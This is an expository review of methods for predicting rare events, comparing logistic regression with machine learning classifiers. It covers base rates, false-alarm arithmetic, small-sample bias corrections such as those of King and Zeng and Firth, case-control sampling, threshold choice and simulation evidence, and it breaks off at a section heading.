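# Predicting extremely rare events: machine learning compared with traditional econometric methods

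## Rare events and the needle-in-a-haystack problem

Rare-event prediction is the attempt to identify the few cases, among a very large number, that will turn out to be wars, banking crises, frauds, machine breakdowns or breakthrough inventions. Political scientists and economists have mostly used regression models, above all logistic regression. Machine learning offers a broader set of methods, and researchers disagree about how many more events those methods find and how many false alarms they produce in doing so.

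A rare event is a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in a very small share of cases, usually about 1% or less. That share is the base rate. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, a much-used paper from political science, put the boundary loosely: events are rare when non-events outnumber them by dozens to thousands of times. Their own data covered every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of 303,814 such pairs, 1,042 were at war, a base rate of 0.34%. Hain and Jurowetzki (2020), in *Introduction to Rare-Event Predictive Modeling for Inferential Statisticians*, worked with about 6.5 million patents, of which some 0.6% counted as breakthroughs.

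*A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) uses a finer scale, sorting 73 datasets into four levels of rarity.

| Level | Share of cases that are events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R1, extremely rare | 0–1% | Credit-card fraud; paper breaks in a paper mill; failures of telecommunications equipment |
| R2, very rare | 1–5% | Oil spills in satellite radar images; air-pressure failures in trucks |
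| R3, moderately rare | 5–10% | Hazardous seismic bumps in coal mines |
| R4, frequently rare | Above 10% | Repeat offending |

About 41% of the naturally rare datasets in the survey fall into R1. The scale is coarsest where the differences matter most, because R1 includes both an event that occurs in one case in a hundred and one that occurs in one in a million.

Base rates also depend on how researchers define the event and which cases they include. Hain and Jurowetzki defined a breakthrough as a patent among the 1% most cited of its year, but they computed the cut-off only among patents with at least one citation, so breakthroughs made up only 0.6% of the full data. Most of King and Zeng's country pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, had no realistic prospect of war. Dropping such pairs raises the base rate but narrows the question from wars between any two countries to wars between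 countries that might plausibly fight.

An event can be rare overall but likely in a particular case. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of methods for extremes, draws this distinction, and all prediction of rare events relies on it. War is improbable between two countries picked at random, but much more likely between two that have massed troops on their shared border. A model is useful to the extent that its variables tell such high-risk cases apart from the rest.

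### Two kinds of model and two aims

Logistic regression, or logit, is the standard econometric model of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of −4.6 gives 1%, and a sum of −9.2 gives about 1 in 10,000. Researchers fit the model by choosing the weights that make the observed record of events and non-events most probable. Each weight is easy to interpret because it is the change in the logarithm of the odds when its variable rises by one unit. Unless the researcher adds special terms, that change is the same whatever the values of the other variables. When events are few, the estimated probabilities tend to be too low, a bias that King and Zeng showed how to correct.

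A classifier is any model that scores cases by how likely they are to be events, so logit is itself a classifier. Machine learning adds classifiers that do not fix the shape of the relationship beforehand. A classification tree finds the variable and cut-off that best separate events from non-events, splits the data there, and repeats the search within each part. Without a limit, it can keep splitting until every case has its own branch, so that it fits its own data perfectly but predicts new cases badly. A random forest reduces this risk by growing many trees, each on a different random resample of the data and with a random choice of variables at each split, and then taking a majority vote. Such models can pick up a variable that matters only in combination with another, which a plain logit misses. But as Hain and Jurowetzki note, nobody can tell how a random forest works by inspecting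 it, and flexible models need a lot of data before their flexibility improves predictions.

The two traditions developed for different purposes. An econometrician usually wants a sound estimate of one variable's effect, such as whether a shared border makes war more likely when everything else is held equal. A forecaster wants a good prediction for a new case and may not care which variables produce it. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) called the first explanatory modelling, the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and the second predictive modelling. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), writing for economists in *Machine Learning*, likewise hold that machine learning "solves a different problem" from the one econometricians usually work on.

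Why should a true explanation not also give the best prediction? Shmueli's answer starts from a standard breakdown of the expected squared error of a prediction:

expected error = variance of the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

Prediction error comes from noise that no model can remove, bias from giving the model the wrong form, and variance from having only a sample to fit it on. Someone testing a theory tries above all to keep bias small, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and will accept a somewhat wrong model if its estimates are steadier. Shmueli shows that the wrong model can predict better than the correct one. This works against machine learning for rare events, because a flexible model's estimates are unsteady when the data contain only a handful of events, and a crude logit may then predict better.

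Econometricians often add a separate control for every firm, country or year, which protects the estimate of the effect they care about. According to Hain and Jurowetzki, this "typically leads to terrible out-of-sample prediction", since the control for one firm doesn't help predict outcomes for a firm that wasn't in the model's data. In some fields, predictive claims have also gone largely untested. Shmueli cites a search of 1,072 articles in two leading information-systems journals from 1990 to 2006, which found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims and only seven that modelled or tested prediction properly. Practice in econometrics and machine learning may be converging. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2025) urging economists to learn machine learning treats searching for a specification that gives significant results as a form of overfitting, and points to machine learning's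 use of separate training and test data as a source of remedies.

A published logit that forecasts badly may still have served its original purpose well, so a fair comparison with machine learning needs a logit built to forecast.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant, published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. He reported that more than 95% of them were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather-research centre CAWCR, sets out his results in a two-by-two table.

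| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Not flagged: "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out the same year that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2%. At a base rate of 1.8%, accuracy mostly measures how often the event doesn't occur.

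Three other measures are more informative. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the forecaster flags, 28 of 51, or 55%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events flagged, 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real events, 28 of 100, or 28%. A tornado was about 15 times as likely when Finley forecast one as it was in general, so his forecasts had real skill, which can't be seen from the comparison with "never".

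The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that are false. For Finley, the rate is 2.6% and the ratio is 72%. Even specialists make mistakes with these terms. An article on this confusion in *Weather and Forecasting* needed a *Corrigendum* (2009), partly because its two-by-two table reversed the usual layout.

Finley gave yes-or-no forecasts, whereas a classifier gives each case a score, and somebody must choose the threshold above which cases are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. At the lowest threshold, the classifier flags everything, so its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are both 100%. AUC, a common measure, summarises how well the scores rank events above non-events across all thresholds, but it does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.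 The usual threshold of 50% is a poor choice for rare events. Weiss (2004), in *Mining with Rarity*, reports that when events are extremely scarce, systems tuned for accuracy often produce no rule for predicting them. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated base rates from 1 in 100 down to one in a million and found that accuracy and several other common measures push the best threshold towards 0% or 100%, so that the model flags everything or nothing. His alternative measures, applied to credit defaults, gave thresholds between 4% and 9%.

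### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 cases are events, a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and that a classifier flags 99% of events and 1% of non-events. It correctly flags 99 events and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 non-events. Of the 10,098 flagged cases, 99 are events, so precision is about 1%.

Writing b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula, a case of Bayes' theorem, is:

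precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The table shows how precision responds to each ingredient, with 1,000,000 cases throughout.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
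| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |

A tenfold rise in the base rate and a tenfold fall in the false-alarm rate increase the share of alarms that are real by almost the same amount. Catching the last missed event barely changes that share. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate, which here is 1 in 10,000.

The same limit appears in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026), a mathematical statistics paper that studies which predictor has the highest precision when the rates of events and alarms are fixed. Precision cannot exceed the number of events divided by the number of alarms. With 100 events and 10,098 alarms, no model can have precision above 0.99%, and the forecaster can increase that limit only by raising fewer alarms.

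Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument early for computer security. He imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins, and has a single security officer with other duties. If the detection system wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of around 2%. At a rate of one in 100,000, precision rises to 66% for a system that catches every break-in and 58% for one that misses three in ten. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and mills to suggest that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He compared published test results with the false-alarm rate needed to keep that trust. The best systems came close, but several had rates ten to a thousand times too high. He acknowledged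 that two break-ins a day was an assumption, but the conclusion requires only that break-ins be very rare compared with ordinary activity.

A classifier with low precision can still be useful. In the example of 1,000,000 cases, events are 98 times as common in the flagged group as in the full set, and a person who checks the 10,098 flagged cases finds 99 of the 100 events after looking at about 1% of the files. That is well worth doing if each check takes a few minutes, but 101 false alarms for each real one may be intolerable if acting on an alarm means freezing somebody's account or evacuating a town.

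### Why rare events are hard to predict

Saying that an event is hard to predict "because it is rare" can mean any of three things. One is that there are few events to learn from, which Weiss calls absolute rarity. His example is a set of 937 satellite images, of which 41 show oil slicks. Those 41 images have to cover every form a slick can take, and if only one or two show an unusual form, a learning system cannot tell them from errors in the data. More data of the same kind helps, because a class that makes up 1% of records has ten examples in a thousand records and a hundred thousand in ten million.

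Large numbers of non-events cause a different problem, which Weiss calls relative rarity and compares to finding a needle in a haystack. The patent data are a nearly pure example. They contain more than 35,000 breakthroughs, enough to fit almost any model, but for every breakthrough there are well over a hundred ordinary patents that a model can wrongly flag. Collecting another million patents would add breakthroughs and ordinary patents in the same proportion, so precision improves only with variables or a model that can better separate the two.

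Some events are unlike any before, so even many past examples are a poor guide to them. Axelsson describes a trial for the US defence research agency DARPA in which intrusion detectors' sensitivity fell sharply when they faced attacks that were new to them. Their false-alarm rates did not rise correspondingly, but he suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks and left the harmless traffic unchanged. Anomaly detection partly addresses the problem of new events because it learns what ordinary cases look like and flags those that differ, so it needs no examples of the event. The base-rate arithmetic still applies, however, because unusual cases are often harmless.

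The evidence below on how machine learning and regression handle these difficulties comes from statistical theory, simulations, benchmark experiments, systems in live use, and comparisons on historical records of companies, civil wars and banking crises. Researchers can vary one difficulty at a time in theory and simulation, while historical and live tests are closer to the conditions in which people must act on a forecast.

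## What a small number of events does to logistic regression

A logit is fitted to the contrast between events and non-events, and when events are rare it has plenty of one and very few of the other. The weighted sum z, which it turns into the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the case's variables, the slopes b₁, b₂ and so on are their weights, and the intercept b₀ sets the general level of risk. Maximum likelihood means choosing the intercept and slopes that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. The likelihood is the product of the model's event probability for every case with an event and one minus that probability for every case without one. With no variables and 10 events in 1,000 cases, the likelihood is p¹⁰ × (1 − p)⁹⁹⁰, where p is the probability of an event in each case. It is highest at p = 1%, the observed share of events.

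### Why the estimates go wrong

King and Zeng argued that this procedure underestimates the probability of rare events. In their example, the only variable is the level of hostility between two countries, and wars happen mostly at the high end. A researcher with data on hundreds of thousands of peaceful pairs and only five wars can estimate the distribution of hostility almost perfectly for the peaceful pairs but very poorly for the warring ones. The least hostile of the five warring pairs is probably a good deal more hostile than the least hostile pair that could go to war, because the minimum of a sample can never be lower than the minimum of the population. The line that best separates wars from peace in the data therefore lies too far towards the hostile end, and too few pairs are classed as likely to fight.

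King and Zeng also argued that the usual way of turning weights into probabilities makes small probabilities too low. Researchers normally put their best estimate of z into the formula and ignore the margin of error around it. The logit curve bends upwards at small probabilities, so errors in z do not cancel out. If the best estimate of z is −4.6, the formula gives 1.0%. But if z is equally likely to be −3.6 or −5.6, the two probabilities are 2.7% and 0.4%, and their average is 1.5%. King and Zeng recommended averaging over the uncertainty in z, which in practice means first correcting the weights for bias and then adding roughly (0.5 − p) × p × (1 − p) × V to each probability, where V is the variance of the estimated z.

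For the bias in the weights, they worked out a very rough approximation in a special case, a logit with one variable whose slope is fixed at 1, so that only the intercept needs estimating. With n cases and a base rate of p,

bias in the intercept ≈ (p − 0.5) / (n p (1 − p))

When p is small, the numerator is about −0.5 and 1 − p is about 1, so the bias is about −1 / (2np). Since np is the number of events, this is −1 / (2 × number of events). With ten events, the bias is about −0.05, so the estimated odds are about 5% too low, whether there are 1,000 cases or 100,000.

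A logit with no explanatory variables shows where this bias comes from. If the true base rate is 1%, some samples of 1,000 cases will contain 7 events and others 13. The estimated probabilities are then 0.7% and 1.3%, which average 1%, so the estimated probability is right on average. But the intercept is the logarithm of the odds, and three missing events lower it more than three extra events raise it, so the estimated intercept is too low on average. It is −4.95 with 7 events and −4.33 with 13, which average −4.64, compared with a true value of −4.60.

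In larger models, too, the average probability is not too low. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, point out that when a logit is fitted by maximum likelihood, the predicted probabilities for the cases in the data average exactly to the observed share of events, so they cannot all be too low. King and Zeng knew of this constraint, and noted that the slope in their simulations was typically too steep, which partly made up for the low intercept. A logit with a low intercept and a steep slope underestimates the risk of low-risk cases and overestimates the risk of high-risk cases. Puhr and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated 3,000 cases with ten variables and about 30 events. They measured it with the calibration slope, which is 1 for a good model and below 1 when predictions are too spread out. The calibration slope was 0.85 when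 the variables had strong effects and 0.51 when the effects were half as large.

A plain logit's predicted probabilities are not too low on average, though *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on survey estimates, still describes rare-events bias that way. A forecaster who acts only on the highest scores is more likely to get probabilities that are too high.

### The number of events matters more than their rarity

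When events are rare, the approximation for the intercept depends on the number of events but hardly on the number of cases. The sociologist Allison made this point in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012), against a common reading of King and Zeng. In his examples, 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be acceptable, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty, although the base rate is 2% in all three. By the approximation, the odds are too low by 2.4%, 0.2% and 0.02% respectively. With 20 events in 100,000 cases, the error is 2.5%, almost the same as with 20 in 1,000.

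King and Zeng's simulations support Allison. They used the ordinary logit and their corrected version to estimate how much the risk of an event increases when a variable goes from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The true simulated risk became about seven times as high, an increase of a little over 600%. The table arranges their results by the expected number of events (the number of cases multiplied by the base rate).

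| Expected events | Cases | Base rate | Average gap between the two estimates, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 500 | 1.1% | 332 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 173 |
| 14 | 500 | 2.8% | 128 |
| 22 | 2,000 | 1.1% | 78 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 2.8% | 63 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 0.15% | 54 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 2.8% | 28 |

The gap roughly halves each time the number of events doubles, and the base rate makes little difference. The sample of 20,000 cases has only 30 events, though King and Zeng took its result as a sign that no sample is large enough if events are sufficiently rare. In their full war data, with 1,042 wars, the approximate bias in the intercept is −0.0005, which is too small to matter.

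The number of events needed depends on how many coefficients the researcher wants to estimate. Allison mentions a rule of thumb of at least ten events per coefficient. *When Bayes goes bad* reports recommendations of 10 to 20 events per variable, and up to 50 when the data are also used to select the variables, but adds that total sample size and the base rate matter too. Allison told a reader of his post who had two events in 214 cases that "sometimes you just have to give up". Another reader, with 760 events in 84,361 cases, found almost no difference between an ordinary logit and a corrected one.

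### Separation and Firth's penalty

With very few events, maximum likelihood can fail to give a finite estimate. This happens under separation, when a variable, or a combination of variables, splits events from non-events perfectly. If every pair of countries above a certain level of hostility went to war and no pair below it did, a steeper slope would always fit the data better, so the estimate would be infinite. A partial split can cause the same problem. If every war in the data was between countries that share a border, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated risk for pairs without a shared border approaches zero.

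Logistic regression estimates are finite only if events and non-events overlap in their predictor values, and a handful of events may fail to overlap with the rest by chance. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) simulated logits with three variables. At a base rate of 1% and 100 cases, samples averaged less than one event, and the ordinary fit was unstable in a large fraction of them, though it became steadier as events accumulated. The paper warns against treating a fitted probability of 0 or 1 in such data as evidence that an event is impossible or certain.

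According to *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026), a paper on software for diagnosing separation, even experienced analysts do not reliably detect the problem from ordinary regression output, and others may interpret the coefficients as if nothing were wrong. The paper also advises against the obvious remedy of dropping the variable responsible, since it may be among the best predictors. Some software drops both the variable and the affected cases. A reader of Allison's post reported losing around 1,000 of about 13,000 cases because Stata, a statistics package, had left out variables that predicted the outcome perfectly.

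The usual remedy is a penalty that the statistician David Firth published in 1993. It multiplies the likelihood by a factor, known as the Jeffreys prior, that is largest when every probability is 50%, which keeps the fitted probabilities from being driven all the way to 0 or 1. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis, 2018) proves that the estimates are then always finite and that the penalty pulls probabilities towards 50%. The penalty also removes most of the small-sample bias in the weights. King and Zeng found that Firth's estimates and their own bias-corrected weights almost always differed by less than half a percent. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* (Williams, 2018), a teaching handout, summarises simulations by Heinz Leitgöb. In these, King and Zeng's method overcorrected somewhat in samples below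 about 200 cases, while Firth's estimates seemed unbiased even with very few events.

Allison thought a case could be made for always using Firth's penalty, but Puhr and colleagues show that it can make predicted probabilities too high on average. In their example, events make up 5 of the 100 cases without a risk factor and 1 of the 5 cases with it. Maximum likelihood gives the observed shares, 5% and 20%. Firth's penalty here amounts to adding half a case to each of the four cells of the table, which gives 5.5 out of 101, or 5.4%, and 1.5 out of 6, or 25%. The average probability rises from 5.7% to 6.4% because half of the added cases are events. As a rough rule, a logit with k variables gains (k + 1)/2 imaginary events. That hardly matters with 2,000 real events, but with ten variables and 30 events it makes the average probability about 18% too high.

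King and Zeng's preferred method exactly doubles this error, because it adds the allowance for uncertainty on top of the corrected weights. They knew it was biased. Subtracting the allowance would have given nearly unbiased probabilities, but adding it gave smaller errors overall in their simulations, most of which used one variable and 1,000 cases. Puhr and colleagues tested the method with ten variables and found that it did worst in almost every setting. The number of variables probably explains much of the disagreement, since by the rough rule, the doubled error is only about 7% with one variable and 28 events.

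The next table gives their results for 3,000 cases, a base rate of 1% and variables with weak effects. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error of the individual probabilities.

| Method | Average probability too high by | Typical error, in percentage points | Calibration slope (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0% | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Firth's penalty | 17.9% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
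| Firth's penalty with corrected intercept | 0% | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| King and Zeng's preferred method | 35.9% | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0% | 0.60 | 1.35 |

The corrected intercept in the third row comes from Puhr and colleagues' method, which keeps Firth's slopes and re-estimates only the intercept so that the average predicted probability again equals the observed share of events. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) recommends the same correction when separation prevents fitting an ordinary logit.

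Ridge regression penalises large slopes directly, using the data to set the strength of the penalty. It had the smallest errors in all but one of Puhr and colleagues' scenarios, although its slopes were badly biased towards zero and its predictions were too close to the average. This is another example of Shmueli's trade-off between bias and variance. Someone testing a theory of war has good reason to prefer Firth's penalty, but a logit meant as a serious competitor to machine learning should probably use ridge or a similar method. Even so, with about 30 events and a base rate of 1%, ridge's typical error was more than half the average probability.

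Separation also distorts predicted probabilities less than it distorts coefficients. Even an infinite coefficient may only change a case's predicted risk from one in a thousand to zero. *Time-Specific Multinomial Logistic Regression for Competing Risks* (2026) reports simulations in which some groups had fewer than one event on average. The ordinary coefficient estimates were far from the true values and Firth's penalized estimates were close, but the predicted probabilities were accurate with or without the penalty.

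### Keeping all the events and only some of the non-events

If the number of events limits what a logit can estimate, most of the non-events may be unnecessary. King and Zeng proposed collecting all the events and a random sample of the non-events, a design that epidemiologists call a case-control study. In the war data, a researcher could keep the 1,042 pairs at war and draw 1,042 of the 302,772 that were not, which leaves 2,084 observations instead of 303,814. King and Zeng estimated that this could save about 99% of the variable costs of collecting data. Researchers could spend the savings on variables that are too expensive to measure for every pair, such as how leaders perceive each other.

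Half of the observations in this sample are wars, so an uncorrected logit gives far too high a probability of war. For a correctly specified logit, only the intercept needs repair. If τ is the true base rate and s the share of events in the sample, the researcher subtracts

ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (s / (1 − s)) ]

When s is one half and τ is 0.34%, the first fraction is about 293 and the second is 1, so the correction subtracts the logarithm of 293, about 5.68, from z. A pair with z = 3 in the sample appears to have a 95% chance of war, but the correction lowers z to −2.68 and the chance to 6.4%. The order of the pairs does not change, so AUC stays the same, but the uncorrected probability is far too high to use as a forecast. The correction also works for a neural network with a logistic output. It does not make the probabilities accurate when researchers balance the data with synthetic events,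 as *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found for one popular technique.

In this design, selection may depend on the outcome but on nothing else, a condition that is easy to violate. King and Zeng give the example of a study comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also differ in having sought care and found the right specialist, so a logit's coefficients would reflect those differences as well as the causes of cancer.

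King and Zeng advised collecting no more than roughly two to five non-events for each event, unless extra non-events cost nothing. In *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Wang (2020) later proved that when the data grow and events become ever rarer, the variance of the estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of events, not the number of cases. In his simulations, he raised the number of cases from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while the expected number of events rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell about ninefold, which is close to the eightfold increase in events and far below the thousandfold increase in cases.

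Wang's formulas can also be used to calculate how much precision is lost by discarding non-events. For a variable with little effect, keeping m non-events per event multiplies the variance of its slope by about 1 + 1/m. Keeping one non-event per event therefore doubles the variance, keeping five raises it by 20%, and keeping 25 raises it by 4%. In another simulation, with 100,000 cases and about 400 events, he found that keeping a little over a tenth of the non-events did almost as well as keeping them all. Copying the events to balance the data is worse. If each event appears a random number of times, twice on average, the variance rises by 25%, because the copies add random noise and no new information.

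A researcher who samples only some of the non-events can either correct the intercept or give each sampled non-event extra weight to stand for those left out. Wang showed that correcting the intercept gives more precise estimates, but his proof assumes that the logit has the right form. King and Zeng preferred weighting when a researcher is unsure of that, as social scientists usually are.

Recent work has extended the result beyond the plain logit. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, studied tests of whether a variable is related to the outcome. When they held the number of events at 100 and raised the number of cases from 200 to 2,000, the chance of detecting a real but weak relationship levelled off well below 100%. It quickly approached 100% when events grew along with the cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-invariant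 Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models*, proved that the number of events also governs precision when the method has to select the relevant variables from a longer list. They also developed a rule for choosing the most informative non-events to keep when a researcher must discard most of them. Their rule does not depend on the units of measurement, whereas under earlier rules, rescaling a variable could make the selection little better than random.

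Extra non-events still help up to a point, because they show what ordinary cases look like. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens when the number of non-events grows without limit and the events stay the same. In his simplest example, which has a single event, the estimated slope is 1.57 with 10 non-events, 1.07 with 100, and 1.0003 with 100,000, close to its limit of 1. The intercept keeps falling because the event becomes a smaller and smaller share of the data.

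Owen's result also implies that, in the limit and under mild conditions, the slopes depend on the events only through their average. He tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were biologically active. When he replaced all 608 with one imaginary compound that had their average properties, the slopes changed by much less than their margins of error. If wars came in two very different kinds, a plain logit with a vast number of peaceful pairs would therefore give nearly the same slopes as if every war resembled the average one. Adding more peaceful pairs would not help, so the researcher would have to add terms for the two kinds or use a more flexible classifier that could find them, provided there were enough wars of each kind to learn from.

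### When no probability exceeds 50%

With rare events, a good logit may give no case a probability above 50% and so predict no events at the usual threshold. If 100 pairs of countries each have a 10% chance of war, about ten of them will fight, and a calibrated model gives all 100 a probability of 10%, which is still 29 times the base rate in King and Zeng's data. Researchers sometimes conclude that such a model has failed because it predicts no events, but the problem is the 50% threshold.

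The same thing happens with newer models. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tested TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to classify rows in tables of data. In an example with 25 cases and a base rate of 10%, it missed about 80% of events at a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold to the base rate brought the model closer to its best balance between misses and false alarms. But AUC also fell as events became scarcer, and changing the threshold cannot correct this.

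Many researchers respond by rebalancing the data until some predicted probabilities pass 50%. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, notes that moving the threshold of a well-calibrated model can often achieve the same gain in sensitivity. It cites simulations of logistic regression in which rebalancing made the predicted risks much too high. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of space launchers, compared the two approaches. Moving the threshold classified faults best without changing the probabilities, while the other remedies made calibration worse. The right threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and there is seldom reason to set it at 50%.

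## Machine learning classifiers with few events: how they work and what simulations show

A flexible classifier can learn two kinds of war separately, but it then has fewer events for learning each kind. If the data contain 30 wars, there may be 15 of each kind, and a model that divides the cases more finely has even fewer in each group.

### How each classifier produces a score

Suppose the risk of war is 0.1% for an ordinary pair of countries, 0.2% if they share a border, 0.2% if they have massed troops, and 10% if both are true. If a border and massed troops each double the odds in a plain logit, both together can only quadruple them, which gives 0.4%. The researcher can add an interaction, a third variable that equals 1 when both conditions hold, but has to suspect the combination beforehand. A plain logit has similar trouble with thresholds. If a company's risk of failure is flat until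 its debts exceed its assets and then jumps, the model spreads the jump over the whole range of debt.

A classification tree can find both patterns by itself. It might split the pairs by troops and then split those with massed troops by border. Each final group is called a leaf, and its score is the share of its training cases that were events. If 200 pairs have both a border and massed troops and 20 of them fought, any new pair in that leaf gets a score of 10%. Scores based on fewer events are less reliable. With 30 events, three rounds of splitting can produce eight leaves that average fewer than four events each, and two more or fewer by chance would change a typical leaf's score by about half.

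A random forest scores a case by averaging the share of events in the leaf it falls into across hundreds of trees, or by taking the share of trees that classify it as an event. Because each tree can grow until its leaves hold only a few cases, the forest can fit its training data almost perfectly.

Boosting grows small trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones have left. At a base rate of 1%, it can start by giving every case a probability p of 1%, so the error is 0.99 for each event and −0.01 for each non-event. Suppose the first tree finds a leaf with 100 cases and 10 events. A standard formula for the change in z, the sum that the logit curve turns into a probability, is

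change in z = sum of errors / sum of p(1 − p)

In this example, the full adjustment is 9 / 0.99, or about 9.1. With a cautious setting, the model adds only a tenth of that to z, which raises z from −4.60 to −3.69 and the probability from 1% to 2.4%. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, and the final score adds up all the changes. XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM are widely used versions of this method. With few events, later trees can fit chance features of individual cases, so researchers limit the number and depth of the trees.

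Penalised regression includes ridge, which shrinks all of a logit's slopes; the lasso, which sets many of them to exactly zero; and the elastic net, which combines the two. None of these methods finds a threshold or an interaction that the researcher has not supplied. But the researcher can supply dozens of candidates and use the penalty to shrink or remove those with little support, which usually requires fewer events than a free search through all possible splits.

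### How many events flexible methods need

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, measured how much data five modelling methods need, using the records of three groups of patients. They copied each group's records 6 to 20 times to get a large population, fitted the five methods to it, and used each fitted model in turn to generate new outcomes. They then trained all five methods on samples of increasing size from one half of the population and tested them on the other half. They measured overfitting, which they called optimism, as the AUC in the training sample minus the AUC in the test half.

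With roughly 20 to 50 events per variable, logit had a stable AUC, and its training AUC only slightly overstated its performance on new patients. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (which separate the classes with a flexible boundary) were still unstable above 200 events per variable, and their training AUCs were still too high. But the random forest's AUC on new patients was similar to the logit's, so the main danger was that a researcher would believe the training figure. The rarest outcome in the study, an abnormal brain scan after a minor head injury, occurred in 7.6% of patients, well above the base rates of wars or frauds.

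The simulations also showed a "home advantage" for whichever method had generated the outcomes. The table shows AUCs on the test half for models trained on the largest samples.

| Patients | Outcomes generated by | Logit | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traumatic brain injury | Logit | 0.806 | 0.744 |
| Traumatic brain injury | Random forest | 0.817 | 0.988 |
| Minor head injury | Logit | 0.786 | 0.728 |
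| Minor head injury | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.916 |

A simulation that generated outcomes with only one of the two methods, logit or random forest, would have found that method the better predictor. The copying probably also inflated the 0.988. Each brain-injury patient appears ten times, so almost all the patients in the test half have copies in the training half, which favours a method that memorises cases.

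Simulations are well suited to measuring bias and calibration, because the researcher knows every case's true probability and can draw thousands of samples from the same population. Their main weakness as evidence on which method is best is that the researcher also decides whether that population contains thresholds and interactions, and nobody knows how many of these the real causes of war or bankruptcy involve.

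One partial remedy is to look for a method that does well whichever model generated the data. Nanayakkara, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the predictive performance of regression and machine learning models*, did this for the recurrence of thyroid cancer, with 13 variables and few events. They generated outcomes with each of eight methods, including random forests and two kinds of boosting, and trained all eight on samples of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. Ridge, lasso and elastic net did best whichever method had generated the outcomes. Random forests did poorly and overfitted more as the samples grew, although more data normally reduces overfitting. Repeated patients may be part of the reason, because the training and test patients were all drawn with replacement from one hospital unit's records.

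Later work has weakened the idea that a fixed number of events per variable is enough. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models is not simply related to events per variable* tested ratios from 2 to 50. Newer formulas also take account of the base rate and of how well the variables are expected to predict. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) used one of these formulas to plan simulations with eight variables and a true AUC of 0.85. The formula required about 193 events at a base rate of 50%, 49 at 20%, and 36 at 2%, so the number of events per variable fell from 24 to fewer than five. At the 2% base rate, a sample with 36 events also includes more than 1,700 non-events.

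### Balancing the data

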